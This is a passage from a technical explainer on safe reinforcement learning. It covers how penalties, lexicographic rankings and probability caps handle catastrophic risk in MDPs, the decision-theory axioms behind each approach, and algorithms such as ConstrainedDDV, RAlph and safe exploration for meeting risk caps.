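For a catastrophe, this rule can be far too strict. If the planner assigns a cost of 1 to entering the catastrophic state, any run that ends in catastrophe exceeds the cap, so only policies with zero risk qualify. If the planner instead assigns each action a cost equal to its probability of causing a catastrophe, the accumulated cost includes risks that the process has already survived. In the three-state process behind policies A to D, each step adds at least 0.02 and a run can last any number of steps. No policy qualifies, however high the cap, because a long enough run will exceed it.

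A milder rule ignores past risks and applies the same cap afresh in every state that the process can reach before a catastrophe:

ξ(π from s) ≤ τ for every such state s

Policy B then meets a cap of 0.05, because its remaining risk is always 0.05 while the process is running. But a single state where no policy can meet the cap can still make the problem infeasible. Suppose one run in 1,000 reaches a state where the lowest possible risk is 30%. That state adds only 0.0003 to the risk measured from the start, but no policy can reduce the risk there to 5%. Lee and colleagues therefore tell the agent to take the least risky action wherever no action meets the cap.

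They also found that a simple learning algorithm may never converge under this rule. In their example, an agent can move left, towards a nearby failure state, or right, towards a second state from which it sometimes reaches a goal and sometimes drops back. It moves as intended 70% of the time. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent prefers to go left, which ends the run sooner. The cap is 0.85.

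If the agent always heads right, its risk is 0.59. If it heads left once and right from then on, its risk is 0.82, so the algorithm classifies left as safe and switches to it. But if the agent heads left every time, its risk is 0.89, so the algorithm switches back to right, and the cycle repeats forever.

Lee and colleagues break the cycle by keeping an action excluded once it has failed the test. The agent then settles on going right, with a risk of 0.59, well below the cap. If it were allowed to randomise, it could go left on about 82% of its visits and meet the cap exactly.

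### Limits that must hold in every run

Some limits have to hold every time. An **almost-sure constraint** requires the total cost to stay within a budget B with probability 1:

P(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H ≤ B) = 1

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a separate problem from the usual limit on expected cost, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that it is stricter. An **anytime constraint**, which McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduce, requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step:

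P(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every k) = 1

A van with a 50-litre tank shows the differences. Suppose it uses 30 litres on half of its days and 60 on the other half, without refuelling. It uses 45 litres on average, so it meets a limit of 50 on expected use but runs out of fuel on half of its days. An almost-sure constraint rules this out. Now suppose the route uses 60 litres before it reaches a pump that adds 40. The net use for the day is 20 litres, which meets the almost-sure constraint. Only the anytime constraint excludes this route, because the van runs out of fuel before it reaches the pump.

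Kushwaha and colleagues also describe limits on each step separately, such as a maximum torque for a robot arm or a maximum dose of a drug. These do not limit the total, because a patient can receive too many doses even if each is small enough.

None of these constraints can replace a cap on risk. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1, a budget of 0 requires zero risk, a budget of 1 allows any risk, and no budget caps the risk at 5%.

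They also require more memory than the yes/no variable provides. Suppose the first of two steps has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the budget is 1. On the second step, the planner can either incur a cost of 1 for a reward of 100, or do nothing. A planner that remembers the first cost can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, for an average reward of 50. Without that memory, taking the reward always risks exceeding the budget, so the planner must do nothing and gets no reward.

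McMahan and Zhu add the running total of costs to the state and show that there is always an optimal deterministic policy that uses it. Finding such a policy is NP-hard, again because the problem includes the knapsack problem. A tiny change in costs can also sharply reduce the best achievable reward. For example, if a route needs 50.1 litres instead of 50, the van can't take it.

### How bad the catastrophe is

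A cap on risk treats all catastrophes alike. Suppose that three policies for an oil terminal have these results:

| Policy | Probability of a spill | Loss if there is a spill | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare small spills | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Rare large spills | 0.04 | 1,000 | 40 | 800 |
| Frequent spills | 0.50 | 150 | 75 | 150 |

A 5% cap on the probability of a spill allows the first two policies and gives no reason to avoid the large spills. The last column gives the **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), which Kushwaha and colleagues define as the expected loss in the worst α% of cases. With α written as a fraction and L for the loss, it is

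CVaR_α(L) = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / α }

A limit of 200 on this average excludes the policy with large spills. But it allows the policy with frequent spills, even though half of that policy's runs end in a spill, because the average depends only on the worst 5% of runs.

If every catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, CVaR measures nothing beyond the risk. The worst 5% of runs then include as many catastrophes as there are, up to 5% of all runs, so

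CVaR_α = min(ξ/α, 1)

When α is 5%, limiting CVaR to 0.4 is the same as capping risk at 2%. CVaR adds information only if the losses differ in size.

Kushwaha and colleagues point out that constraints on CVaR often don't fit the linear structure of constrained MDPs and need special algorithms. A planner can keep the linear program and limit both frequent spills and large ones by setting separate caps, such as 5% for any spill and 0.1% for a spill with a loss above 500. Each extra cap adds one constraint to the program and may add one more state in which the best policy randomises.

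## The preferences behind penalties and caps

A planner who uses a penalty, a lexicographic ranking or a cap also takes a position on how bad a catastrophe is. Decision theorists make such positions explicit by treating each policy as a lottery. It leads to various possible runs with certain probabilities, and the planner has to judge which lotteries are better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proposed four axioms for these judgements in the 1940s:

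- **Completeness.** The planner can compare any two lotteries, even if the result is indifference.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the planner prefers X to Y, the planner also prefers a p chance of X to a p chance of Y when both lotteries otherwise give the same Z.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

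*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) illustrates Independence with two coins. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a planner's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the planner always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

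### What a finite penalty assumes

The penalised score V(π) − M·ξ(π) is an expected utility, where the utility of a run is its reward, minus M if the run ends in catastrophe. Preferences based on a finite penalty therefore satisfy all four axioms.

Because of the Continuity axiom, a planner with a finite penalty will accept some risk of catastrophe for any gain. Suppose it must choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that earns 7 unless a catastrophe happens, in which case it earns nothing and incurs a penalty of M. The two options are equally good when the risk of catastrophe is 7/(7 + M), which is 6.5% for M = 100, 0.7% for M = 1,000 and 0.0007% for M = 1,000,000. To use a penalty of M, the planner has to believe that a catastrophe is exactly as bad as losing M units of reward.

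The four axioms concern preferences over whole runs, while an MDP adds up rewards step by step. Bowling and colleagues studied when summed rewards can express those preferences. Their question came from Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can express any goal. They proved that summed rewards can express the preferences only if a fifth axiom also holds. Roughly, adding the same event before two different futures may shrink the difference between them by a discount factor, but may not change the comparison in any other way.

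A planner who discounts reward but not catastrophe satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. With γ = 0.95, rewards in year 20 have only 36% of their original weight, while the penalty keeps its full weight. Relative to rewards in that year, a penalty of 100 is therefore equivalent to one of 279. If the planner started again in year 20 with the original penalty, the best policy might change, so a penalty can also lead to inconsistent plans.

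### Ranking by risk first

Hausner (1954) showed that a planner who keeps the first three axioms but gives up Continuity still maximises expected utility, with the utility now a list of numbers. The planner compares lists as a dictionary orders words, using later entries only if the earlier ones are equal.

Under a lexicographic ordering, the planner compares second entries only when the first entries tie, so adding a multiple of the first entry to the second doesn't change its preferences. If the first entry is safety and the second is reward, a designer can therefore leave an existing catastrophe penalty in the reward.

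In general, no single number can replace the list. Each level of risk would need its own interval on the number line to hold the different rewards possible at that risk, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible levels of risk than fractions. A problem with finitely many policies has only finitely many levels of risk, so a large enough M can reproduce the ranking.

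Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the list is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) adds an axiom, **Safety First**, that reduces the list to two entries. Under this axiom, some outcome is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than any lottery without it. This breaks Continuity. If X and Y are safe and X is better than Y, then mixing X with any chance of the terrible outcome gives something worse than Y, so no mixture is exactly as good as Y.

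If the planner also satisfies Continuity among safe lotteries, each safe outcome has the utility (0, u) and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). The expected utility of a policy is then

( −ξ, (1 − ξ) × average u of the safe runs )

The first entries for policies A, D, B and C are −0.20, −0.15, −0.05 and −0.04. C's is the highest, so C ranks first without any comparison of rewards.

This utility gives no value to rewards earned in a run that ends in catastrophe. A chemical plant that explodes on its first day is as bad as one that explodes after thirty productive years. The lexicographic ranking that a large penalty produces differs slightly, because it breaks ties by V(π), which includes rewards from before the catastrophe.

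Planning without Continuity takes little extra computation. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, as in an ordinary MDP, and concluded that this property doesn't depend on Continuity. However, their theorem assumes that the planner discounts every entry of the utility, and the safety entry in their own two-part utility has no discount.

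If there are finitely many states and actions and the reward is discounted, the planner can handle undiscounted risk by deleting actions, as it can under a cap of zero. In each state, it deletes every action that raises the risk above the lowest achievable from that state. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions has the lowest possible risk.

### Is any reduction in risk worth any price?

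Rules that put safety first are older than MDPs. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) traces them to Roy (1952), who chose investments by minimising the probability of falling below a disaster level. Most such rules assume that safety comes first, but the 2026 paper derives this priority from irreversibility. It argues that when failure can permanently end a process, evaluating performance only makes sense after dealing with survival.

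This can't be true of every irreversible failure. In the model from the first section, the tigers' extinction is permanent, yet both policies have finite expected reward, so the manager can compare them without giving survival priority. Irreversibility makes a catastrophe worse, but a planner needs a further reason to treat it as infinitely worse than everything else.

*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) shows what such a preference can lead to, using the example of a person who wants to cross a river that ends in a deadly waterfall. They can swim across at any point or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Each stroke has an 80% chance of moving the swimmer forward and a 20% chance of letting the current carry them one place closer to the waterfall.

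Suppose that the river is three strokes wide and the person first walks 20 places upstream. They go over the waterfall only if 20 strokes fail before three succeed, which has a probability of about 1.6 in a trillion. A planner who ranks by risk first still sends them to the bridge, and would do so even if the bridge were a million metres away. Freire and Delgado prove that for any gain in the probability of success, however small, and any extra cost, however large, there is a problem in which this planner accepts the cost to get the gain.

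A related difficulty is that reward may almost never affect the choice of policy. The planner compares rewards only when two policies have exactly the same risk, which rarely happens when a computer calculates risk to many decimal places. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only cases where the planner can't trade one objective against another, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

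One compromise is to allow some slack. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) minimise the second cost among policies whose first cost is within δ of the minimum. When the first cost is risk, this caps risk at ξ₁ + δ, where ξ₁ is the lowest achievable risk. In the example, a slack of 0.01 gives a cap of 0.05, and the planner switches from C to B.

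Miura and colleagues consider it an advantage that some policy can always meet this cap. But slack, like a large penalty, limits only how far the risk exceeds ξ₁, so the cap rises when every policy becomes riskier. If the risk of every policy went up by 0.37, the planner would still choose B, now with a risk of 0.42.

### How a cap violates Independence

Under a cap, the planner prefers any lottery whose risk is at most τ to any lottery whose risk is higher, and among lotteries within the cap, it prefers more reward. The cap does not rank lotteries that exceed it, so the planner needs an extra rule to satisfy Completeness, such as preferring lower risk.

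With a cap of 0.05, the planner prefers B to A, because A's risk of 0.20 exceeds the cap. Suppose a chemical company has a 10% chance of winning a licence for a plant, and must decide in advance whether to run it under policy A or B. Without a licence, it earns nothing and there is no risk of an explosion. The table also gives the score with a penalty of 30.

| Lottery | Expected reward | Risk | Score with M = 30 |
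|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| A if licensed | 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| B if licensed | 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.55 |

Both plans for the licence are now under the cap, so the planner prefers the one with A, reversing the earlier order. This violates Independence, because the two plans differ only in what happens if the company wins the licence. The reversal occurs whenever the chance of a licence is 25% or less, since A's overall risk is then at most 0.05. With the penalty, the planner still prefers B, because the chance of a licence multiplies both scores by the same number. A planner who ranks by risk first also still prefers B.

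A cap can also violate Continuity. Suppose the cap is 0.05, B's risk is exactly 0.05, and A's risk is higher. B is better than C, and C is better than A. Mixing even a one-in-a-million chance of A into B pushes the risk above the cap and makes the mixture worse than C. B alone is better than C, so no mixture of A and B is exactly as good as C, although Continuity requires one.

Bowling and colleagues give similar examples for both axioms, and conclude that constrained MDPs don't always fit their definition of a goal. In the post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári instead concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for anyone who starts with constraints, because no single reward on the same states and actions can represent a constrained problem in general. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove that a reward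 that depends only on the state and action, and not on time, cannot express every problem in a larger class that includes constrained MDPs.

These results show that caps and expected utility are incompatible, but they don't show which one a planner should give up. The case for Independence is that once the company has its licence, the chance that it would not get one no longer matters. A defender of caps can reply that the public cares about the total probability of an explosion, and a plant that is unlikely to be built adds less to that total.

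The reply works only if the company keeps to its plan. Suppose it starts with plan B and pays 0.1 to switch to A, which still leaves it with an expected reward of 0.9 instead of 0.7. If it wins the licence and then applies the cap again, A is no longer allowed, so it pays again to switch back to B, which it could have kept for free.

The company can avoid this by measuring risk only from the original starting point. It then runs the plant by policy A, and the neighbours face a 20% risk of an explosion under a rule meant to limit that risk to 5%. Applying the cap afresh in every state would protect them, but the company would have to give up policy A from the start, even though the policy's overall risk is only 2%.

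### Other objections to caps, and replies

A cap also imposes a sharp cutoff. Under a cap of 5%, a policy with a 4.99% risk of catastrophe is acceptable and one with a 5.01% risk isn't, even if the second would earn a thousand times as much reward. Few people think the risk becomes intolerable at exactly 5%, and a planner can rarely calculate risk precisely enough to tell the two policies apart.

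A planner with a cap on risk places no value on reducing risk below the cap. Suppose two policies satisfy the cap, one earning 7.01 at a risk of 4.9% and the other earning 7.00 at a risk of 0.1%. The planner chooses the first, accepting 49 times the risk for 0.01 more units of reward. Any penalty for catastrophe above about 0.21 units of reward would reverse this choice.

The planner can fix this second problem by using both methods:

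maximise V(π) − M·ξ(π) subject to ξ(π) ≤ τ

Combining the penalty with the cap still gives a constrained MDP, with the expected penalty as part of the reward, and the same linear program solves it. M can be a cautious estimate of how bad the catastrophe is, because the cap still holds if the estimate is too low. The combined rule keeps the cap's sharp threshold and can still violate Independence.

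The best argument for caps is that people who share a decision can agree on a cap without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be. A regulator can announce a maximum probability of an explosion, and an engineer can check a plant's design against it. Neither has to agree with the plant's owner about how many units of lost profit would be as bad as an explosion. One person might think that an explosion is as bad as losing 1,000 units and another that no sum could make up for it, yet both might accept the same cap. With a penalty, they would have to agree on the size of the loss before the planner could begin.

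However, a cap still implies how much reward is worth giving up to avoid a catastrophe, even though nobody has to state the amount. The multiplier from the section on tuned penalties gives this amount, which can vary widely between problems. Suppose two plants both cap the probability of an explosion at 5%. An extra percentage point of risk would earn 0.2 units of reward at the first plant and 20 at the second. Moving one percentage point of permitted risk from the first to the second would gain 19.8 units and leave the expected number of explosions unchanged.

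An economist would call the equal caps wasteful, but people living near the second plant might call them fair, since they would bear the extra risk and might get none of the profit. A public mandate often aims to give everyone the same protection, and a cap for each plant does this better than a common price would.

### The same dispute in planning with dead ends

Researchers who study planning towards a goal have debated the same choice. Two of the options appear in the planners of Kolobov and colleagues, described in the section on large penalties. One planner assigns a finite penalty to dead ends, and the other ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and uses cost to break ties.

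Freire and Delgado object to both. Ranking by probability first leads to the long walk to the bridge. A finite penalty allows a trade-off, but they prove that for every such penalty, there is some problem in which the planner prefers a policy that is less likely to reach the goal. Costs have no upper limit, so a large enough saving can outweigh any finite penalty.

Their alternative is **GUBS** (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), in which a run with total cost C has the utility

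U = u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it doesn't

The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between U_min and U_max. If K is greater than U_max − U_min, any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that fails, whatever they cost. The planner still maximises an expected utility, so GUBS satisfies all four axioms. Although the planner puts the goal first when it compares single runs, it may accept a slightly lower probability of reaching the goal in return for a lower cost.

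Freire and Delgado also calculate how much reliability the planner might give up. Suppose that one policy reaches the goal with probability P and another with a lower probability P′. The planner can prefer the second only if

P′ / P > K / (U_max − U_min + K)

When u ranges from 0 to 1, K = 1 makes the right-hand side 1/2, so the planner might choose a policy that succeeds just over half the time instead of one that always succeeds. With K = 99, the chosen policy's probability of success is at least 99% of the best achievable.

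In their example, one policy reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. A planner that ranks by probability first picks the first policy. Under GUBS, a K above 89 guarantees the same choice whatever the costs are, while a smaller K may lead to the second policy. With the utility function from their experiments, u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the planner switches from the second policy to the first at a K of about 80, if failed runs are so costly that their utility is close to 0.

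This trade-off makes planning harder because the best action depends on how much the run has already cost. With the same function, raising the total cost from 0 to 10 lowers u by 0.63, while raising it from 50 to 60 lowers it by only 0.004. So at the same spot, someone who has walked a long way might go on to the bridge, while someone who has just set out might swim. Freire and Delgado handle this by adding the cost so far to the state, which can make the problem much larger.

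GUBS doesn't cap the probability of failure either, because its guarantee is relative to the best policy available. If that policy reaches the goal 60% of the time, K = 99 guarantees a success rate of only 59.4%.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, caps the probability of failure instead. He argues that a finite penalty has no clear relationship to that probability, and that ranking policies by probability of success first can be too conservative. His planner minimises cost among the policies that fail with probability at most ε. Failure means never reaching the goal, which includes wandering forever as well as getting stuck.

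Otsubo finds this problem hard to solve directly, so he approximates the probability of failure with a discounted cost. Each step spent away from the goal adds a cost of 1 − γ, discounted by γ for every earlier step. The total cost is 1 for a run that never reaches the goal and 1 − γᵀ for a run that reaches it after T steps. This approximation can overstate the risk but, unlike the discounted limits in the previous section, cannot understate it. Every policy that meets the approximate cap therefore also meets the real one.

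Discounting has the drawback that it counts slow successes as partial failures. With γ = 0.99, a run that reaches the goal in ten steps counts as about 0.096 of a failure, so a limit of 5% would exclude a policy that always succeeds in ten steps. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers that figure to about 0.01 and makes the policy acceptable.

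## Meeting the cap when transition probabilities are unknown

The calculations so far assumed that the planner knew the transition probabilities. Planners usually have to estimate them from data or a simulator, so the true risk may exceed a cap of 5% even when the estimated risk is 4%.

### How many runs show that a risk is low

Suppose a planner simulates a policy n times without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The planner therefore needs 299 runs without a catastrophe to claim, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1%. In general, n runs without a catastrophe support a claim that the risk is below about 3/n, so verifying a cap of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs and verifying a cap of one in a million takes about 3 million. If one run ends in catastrophe, the number needed for the 1% claim rises from 299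 to 473.

These figures apply to a single policy that the planner chose before the test. Suppose the planner instead tests 20 policies for 299 runs each, and all of them have a true risk of exactly 1%. Each policy has a 5% chance of finishing its runs without a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The planner would then wrongly claim that this policy's risk is below 1%. About 600 runs per policy would bring the chance of any such mistake back below 5%. A learning algorithm compares far more than 20 policies, and often uses the same data to choose a policy and to estimate its risk.

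### Learning with two value functions

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm extends Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning that doesn't need the transition probabilities. Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the best known policy afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. Geibel and Wysotzki add a second estimate, written R(s, a) here, for the probability of a catastrophe:

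Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a*) ]

R(s, a) ← (1 − α) R(s, a) + α [ c + R(s′, a*) ]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and c is 1 on the step when a catastrophe occurs and 0 on all other steps. The action a* maximizes kQ − R in the next state s′, where k ≥ 0 is a weight.

The algorithm starts at k = 0 with the search for the lowest-risk policy described earlier. It then raises k in small steps, relearning the policy each time, until the estimated risk exceeds the cap. For k above zero, this is equivalent to using a penalty of M = 1/k, so the penalty starts very large and shrinks as k rises. In the example with four policies and a cap of 0.05, an exact version of the algorithm would start at C, move to B once k passed 0.002, and stop when it switched to A at k = 0.05.

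In the six-by-six grid from the first section, the algorithm stopped at k = 0.64. The resulting policy was a compromise between the safest policy and the highest-value one, and its risk was below 0.13 starting from any square outside the error states.

A larger test involved a feed tank that supplies a distillation column. The column works best with a steady flow of 0.8, but the flow into the tank is random. Its average starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and then rises to 1.2. At each of 16 steps, the controller chooses one of 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05 and loses reward equal to the squared difference from 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4, and the run fails if it leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. With a constant outflow of 0.8 and average inflows, the level would peak at 0.74, so slightly above-average inflows would push it over the limit.

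Geibel and Wysotzki compared their results with those of Pu Li and colleagues, who had solved the same problem by mathematical optimisation, assuming normally distributed inflows. The table shows the total squared deviation from 0.8 (lower is better). The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten learning runs, with 1,000 test runs for each policy.

| Controller | Cap of 20% | Cap of 10% |
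|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned controller that reacts to the tank level did best under both caps, but it had information that the fixed schedules lacked. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better under the 20% cap and worse under the 10% cap. Learning's main advantage is that it doesn't need normally distributed inflows or linear equations.

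A harder version also limited the concentrations of two substances in the tank. The lowest risk the algorithm reached was 6.2%, so a planner with a cap of 5% would have concluded that the problem was infeasible. Geibel and Wysotzki thought that measuring more variables, such as the inflow rates, could lower the risk. A policy under the cap may exist even when a learning algorithm doesn't find one.

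The algorithm also isn't guaranteed to find a policy that meets the cap. Its estimates may oscillate if reward and risk have different discount factors, and learning may diverge with neural networks, which the tank experiments used. Because the estimates for the tank varied so much with k, Geibel and Wysotzki took the weight with the highest estimated value among those with an estimated risk below the cap, rather than the largest such weight. This favours policies whose risk the algorithm has underestimated. They point out that a planner can still test the finished policy, but if its measured risk is 10%, even 1,000 test runs leave an uncertainty of nearly two percentage points either way.

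### A guarantee from samples

Taleghan and Dietterich designed ConstrainedDDV to give a guarantee in advance. The planner has a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. Ecological simulators can be slow, so the algorithm tries to make as few calls as possible. Besides the cap τ, the planner chooses three tolerances:

- **ε** is the acceptable shortfall in reward.
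- **ν** is the acceptable error in meeting the cap.
- **δ** is the acceptable probability that the guarantee is wrong.

The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

1. **It calculates confidence intervals.** From the simulator calls so far, it estimates the transition probabilities and computes lower and upper bounds on the reward and the risk of a policy.
2. **It searches over the weight.** A larger weight w, as in the section on tuned penalties, makes reward count for more relative to risk. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible weights, finds the largest w for which even the upper bound on risk is at most τ + ν. Another finds the largest w for which the lower bound on risk is at most τ − ν, so that the data can't yet rule out the stricter cap.
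3. **It checks whether the cap is achievable.** With w = 0, it looks for the lowest-risk policy. If even the lower bound on the risk is at least τ − ν, it reports that there is no feasible policy.
4. **It decides whether to stop.** If both searches give the same weight, and the upper and lower bounds on reward are within ε of each other, it returns the policy.
5. **Otherwise, it collects more data.** It makes another batch of simulator calls, concentrating on the states and actions that should narrow the bounds most, and repeats the process.

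The intervals use a formula called the empirical Bernstein bound. For undiscounted risk, the margin of error after N calls for one state and action is

√( 2 × Var × ln(3/δ₀) / N ) + 3 × ln(3/δ₀) / N

where Var is the sample variance of the next state's risk and δ₀ is the part of δ allotted to this interval. Suppose an action causes a catastrophe 5% of the time and is otherwise safe, and δ₀ is 0.001. The margin is about 5.2 percentage points after 1,000 calls, 1.1 after 10,000 and 0.3 after 100,000. Over several steps, the uncertainty about later states adds to this.

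If the algorithm returns a policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its risk is below τ + ν and its reward is at most ε below that of the best policy with a risk of at most τ − ν. For the reason given in the section on tuned penalties, the comparison covers only policies that some tested weight selects, so it leaves out D and similar policies. Taleghan and Dietterich prove that the number of simulator calls grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

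The guarantee allows risk to exceed the cap by up to the tolerance ν, so a cap of 0.05 with the ν = 0.025 used in the experiments allows a risk of up to 7.5%. A planner who needs to keep risk within 5% could set ν to 0.01 and enter a cap of 0.04. The reward guarantee would then compare only with policies whose risk is at most 3%, and the smaller ν would require more calls.

The tolerance ν also affects what a result of "no feasible policy" means. Under the formal definition, the algorithm should return this result only if every policy available to it has a risk above τ + ν. But the algorithm as printed returns it once it has shown that the lowest risk is at least τ − ν. In the example with four policies, τ is 0.05 and ν is 0.025, so τ − ν is 0.025. With enough samples, the algorithm would report that no policy was feasible, although both B and C meet the cap.

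A planner with a very low cap also needs a very small δ. If δ is 1% and the cap is 0.1%, the chance that misleading data invalidate the guarantee is ten times the risk that the cap allows.

### GridWorld and the tamarisk river

Taleghan and Dietterich first studied GridWorld, the small grid with two catastrophic squares described earlier. With known transition probabilities, no policy could reduce the risk to zero. Lowering the risk from 0.185 to 0.1 reduced the reward only slightly, but as w went from 0.1 to 0, the reward dropped sharply and the risk hardly changed. The move from B to C in the four-policy example has the same pattern. Near such a drop, a small uncertainty about the right weight creates a large uncertainty about the reward, so the algorithm may need a huge number of samples.

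They then tested how many simulator calls ConstrainedDDV needed on GridWorld and on a model of tamarisk, an invasive plant that displaces native plants along rivers. The model river has three segments, each with one site for a plant in the smaller version and two in the larger. Each site contains a native plant, a tamarisk or nothing. The catastrophe is losing all native plants, and the goal is to have native plants at every site. The smaller version starts with one native plant, one tamarisk and one empty site, so losing the one native plant can cause the catastrophe.

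The comparison included three other algorithms:

- an improved version of Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, which estimates the transition probabilities and samples along the policy that currently looks best
- the same algorithm with some random actions added
- an algorithm that samples along the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, ignoring risk, also with random actions added

All four used the same stopping rules. Taleghan and Dietterich averaged the results over ten runs and stopped any run that reached 3 million samples.

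Both versions of Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm did much worse than ConstrainedDDV, and often reached the limit before their confidence intervals were narrow enough. The algorithm that sampled for reward came close to ConstrainedDDV when its rate of random actions was well chosen. ConstrainedDDV almost always needed fewer samples, especially under low caps, which a conservation manager would usually set.

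These problems are very small. The smaller river has three sites with three possible contents each, which gives 27 states, and the larger has at most 729. The comparison measured how quickly the algorithms stopped, not how often their final policies kept to the cap. It supports ConstrainedDDV's way of choosing samples, but doesn't show that the method would work on a river with hundreds of sites.

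### Risk-constrained tree search

A planner can handle much larger problems by giving up the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) introduces RAlph, which combines a cap on risk with a search method from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The transition probabilities are known, but there are too many states to calculate every policy's risk, so RAlph learns to estimate risk from experience.

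Before each action, RAlph builds a tree of possible futures. At the ends of the branches, it uses learned estimates of the remaining reward and risk. It then solves the linear program from the section on capping risk for the tree instead of the whole problem. The solution gives a probability for each possible next action, and RAlph samples an action from these probabilities.

After an action takes effect, RAlph updates the cap. Suppose the cap is 0.6 and an action leads to failure half the time. If the process survives, the remaining risk r has to satisfy 0.5 + 0.5r ≤ 0.6, so the new cap is 0.2.

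To make this update, RAlph has to estimate how much risk the other possible outcomes would have added. In the experiments it used the lowest achievable risk for each, which can make the new cap too high. Suppose the cap is 5% and an action has two equally likely outcomes, each with a risk-free way to continue. After either outcome, the rule would allow a risk of 10%, because it counts the other as risk-free. If the planner used the full allowance in both cases, the total risk would be 10%.

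Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph on mazes in which a robot collects gold while avoiding traps that may destroy it. Each piece of gold doubles the number of states, because the model has to record whether the robot has taken it. The largest maze has only 25 squares but about 6.5 million states. RAlph's results there, over 1,000 test runs for each cap, were:

| Cap | Average reward | Share of runs ending in failure |
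|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 | 0% |
| 10% | 1,311 | 6.2% |
| No cap | 1,276 | 11.0% |

Removing the cap cannot lower an exact planner's reward, so RAlph's policy without a cap was not optimal. Brázdil and colleagues suggest that a low cap can speed up learning because the search then skips the risky parts of the maze. In the first row, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the risk is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

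RAlph's measured risk was within the cap in every test. In a maze with 1,136 states and a cap of 10%, an earlier search method without learned estimates failed in about 65% of runs, compared with 0.1% for RAlph. Brázdil and colleagues report that RAlph learned a good policy in less than 15 minutes even in the largest maze.

They recommend an older method, which solves linear programs over all states, when a guarantee matters more than handling large problems. The largest problem in the paper that introduced that method had 752 states.

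### Safety while learning

A guarantee for the final policy doesn't make the learning process safe. ConstrainedDDV learns in a simulator, where it can cause any number of extinctions without harming real plants, but a robot that learns in the real world may destroy itself before it finds a safe policy.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most exploration methods assume the learner can always get from any state to any other. These methods favour rarely visited states, which would be unsafe when learning to fly a helicopter.

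An alternative is to require that the learner be able to return home. An exploration policy is safe at level p if, when exploration stops at a random time, some return policy would bring the learner home with probability at least p. The learner has to choose the return policy without knowing which model of the world is correct, so it isn't enough for every possible world to have a way back if the learner can't tell which one to take.

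Planning with the average of all possible models can also be misleading. Suppose a rover goes through a one-way gate, and the only way back is a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, the door has a 50% chance of opening on each attempt, so a rover that keeps trying will eventually get out. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

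Moldovan and Abbeel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a policy with the required level of safety exists. Their algorithm therefore uses the average model but subtracts a correction for uncertainty, which makes the requirement stricter than necessary. It solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy, then a constrained MDP to find an exploration policy. In one small grid, moving east was safe with probability 0.8, but the algorithm overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two and allowed the move only when the required safety level was 0.6 or lower.

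They also simulated a rover on a map of a real area of Mars, two kilometres by one, for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. They measured exploration by how much it reduced the uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
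| 70% | 35,975 |
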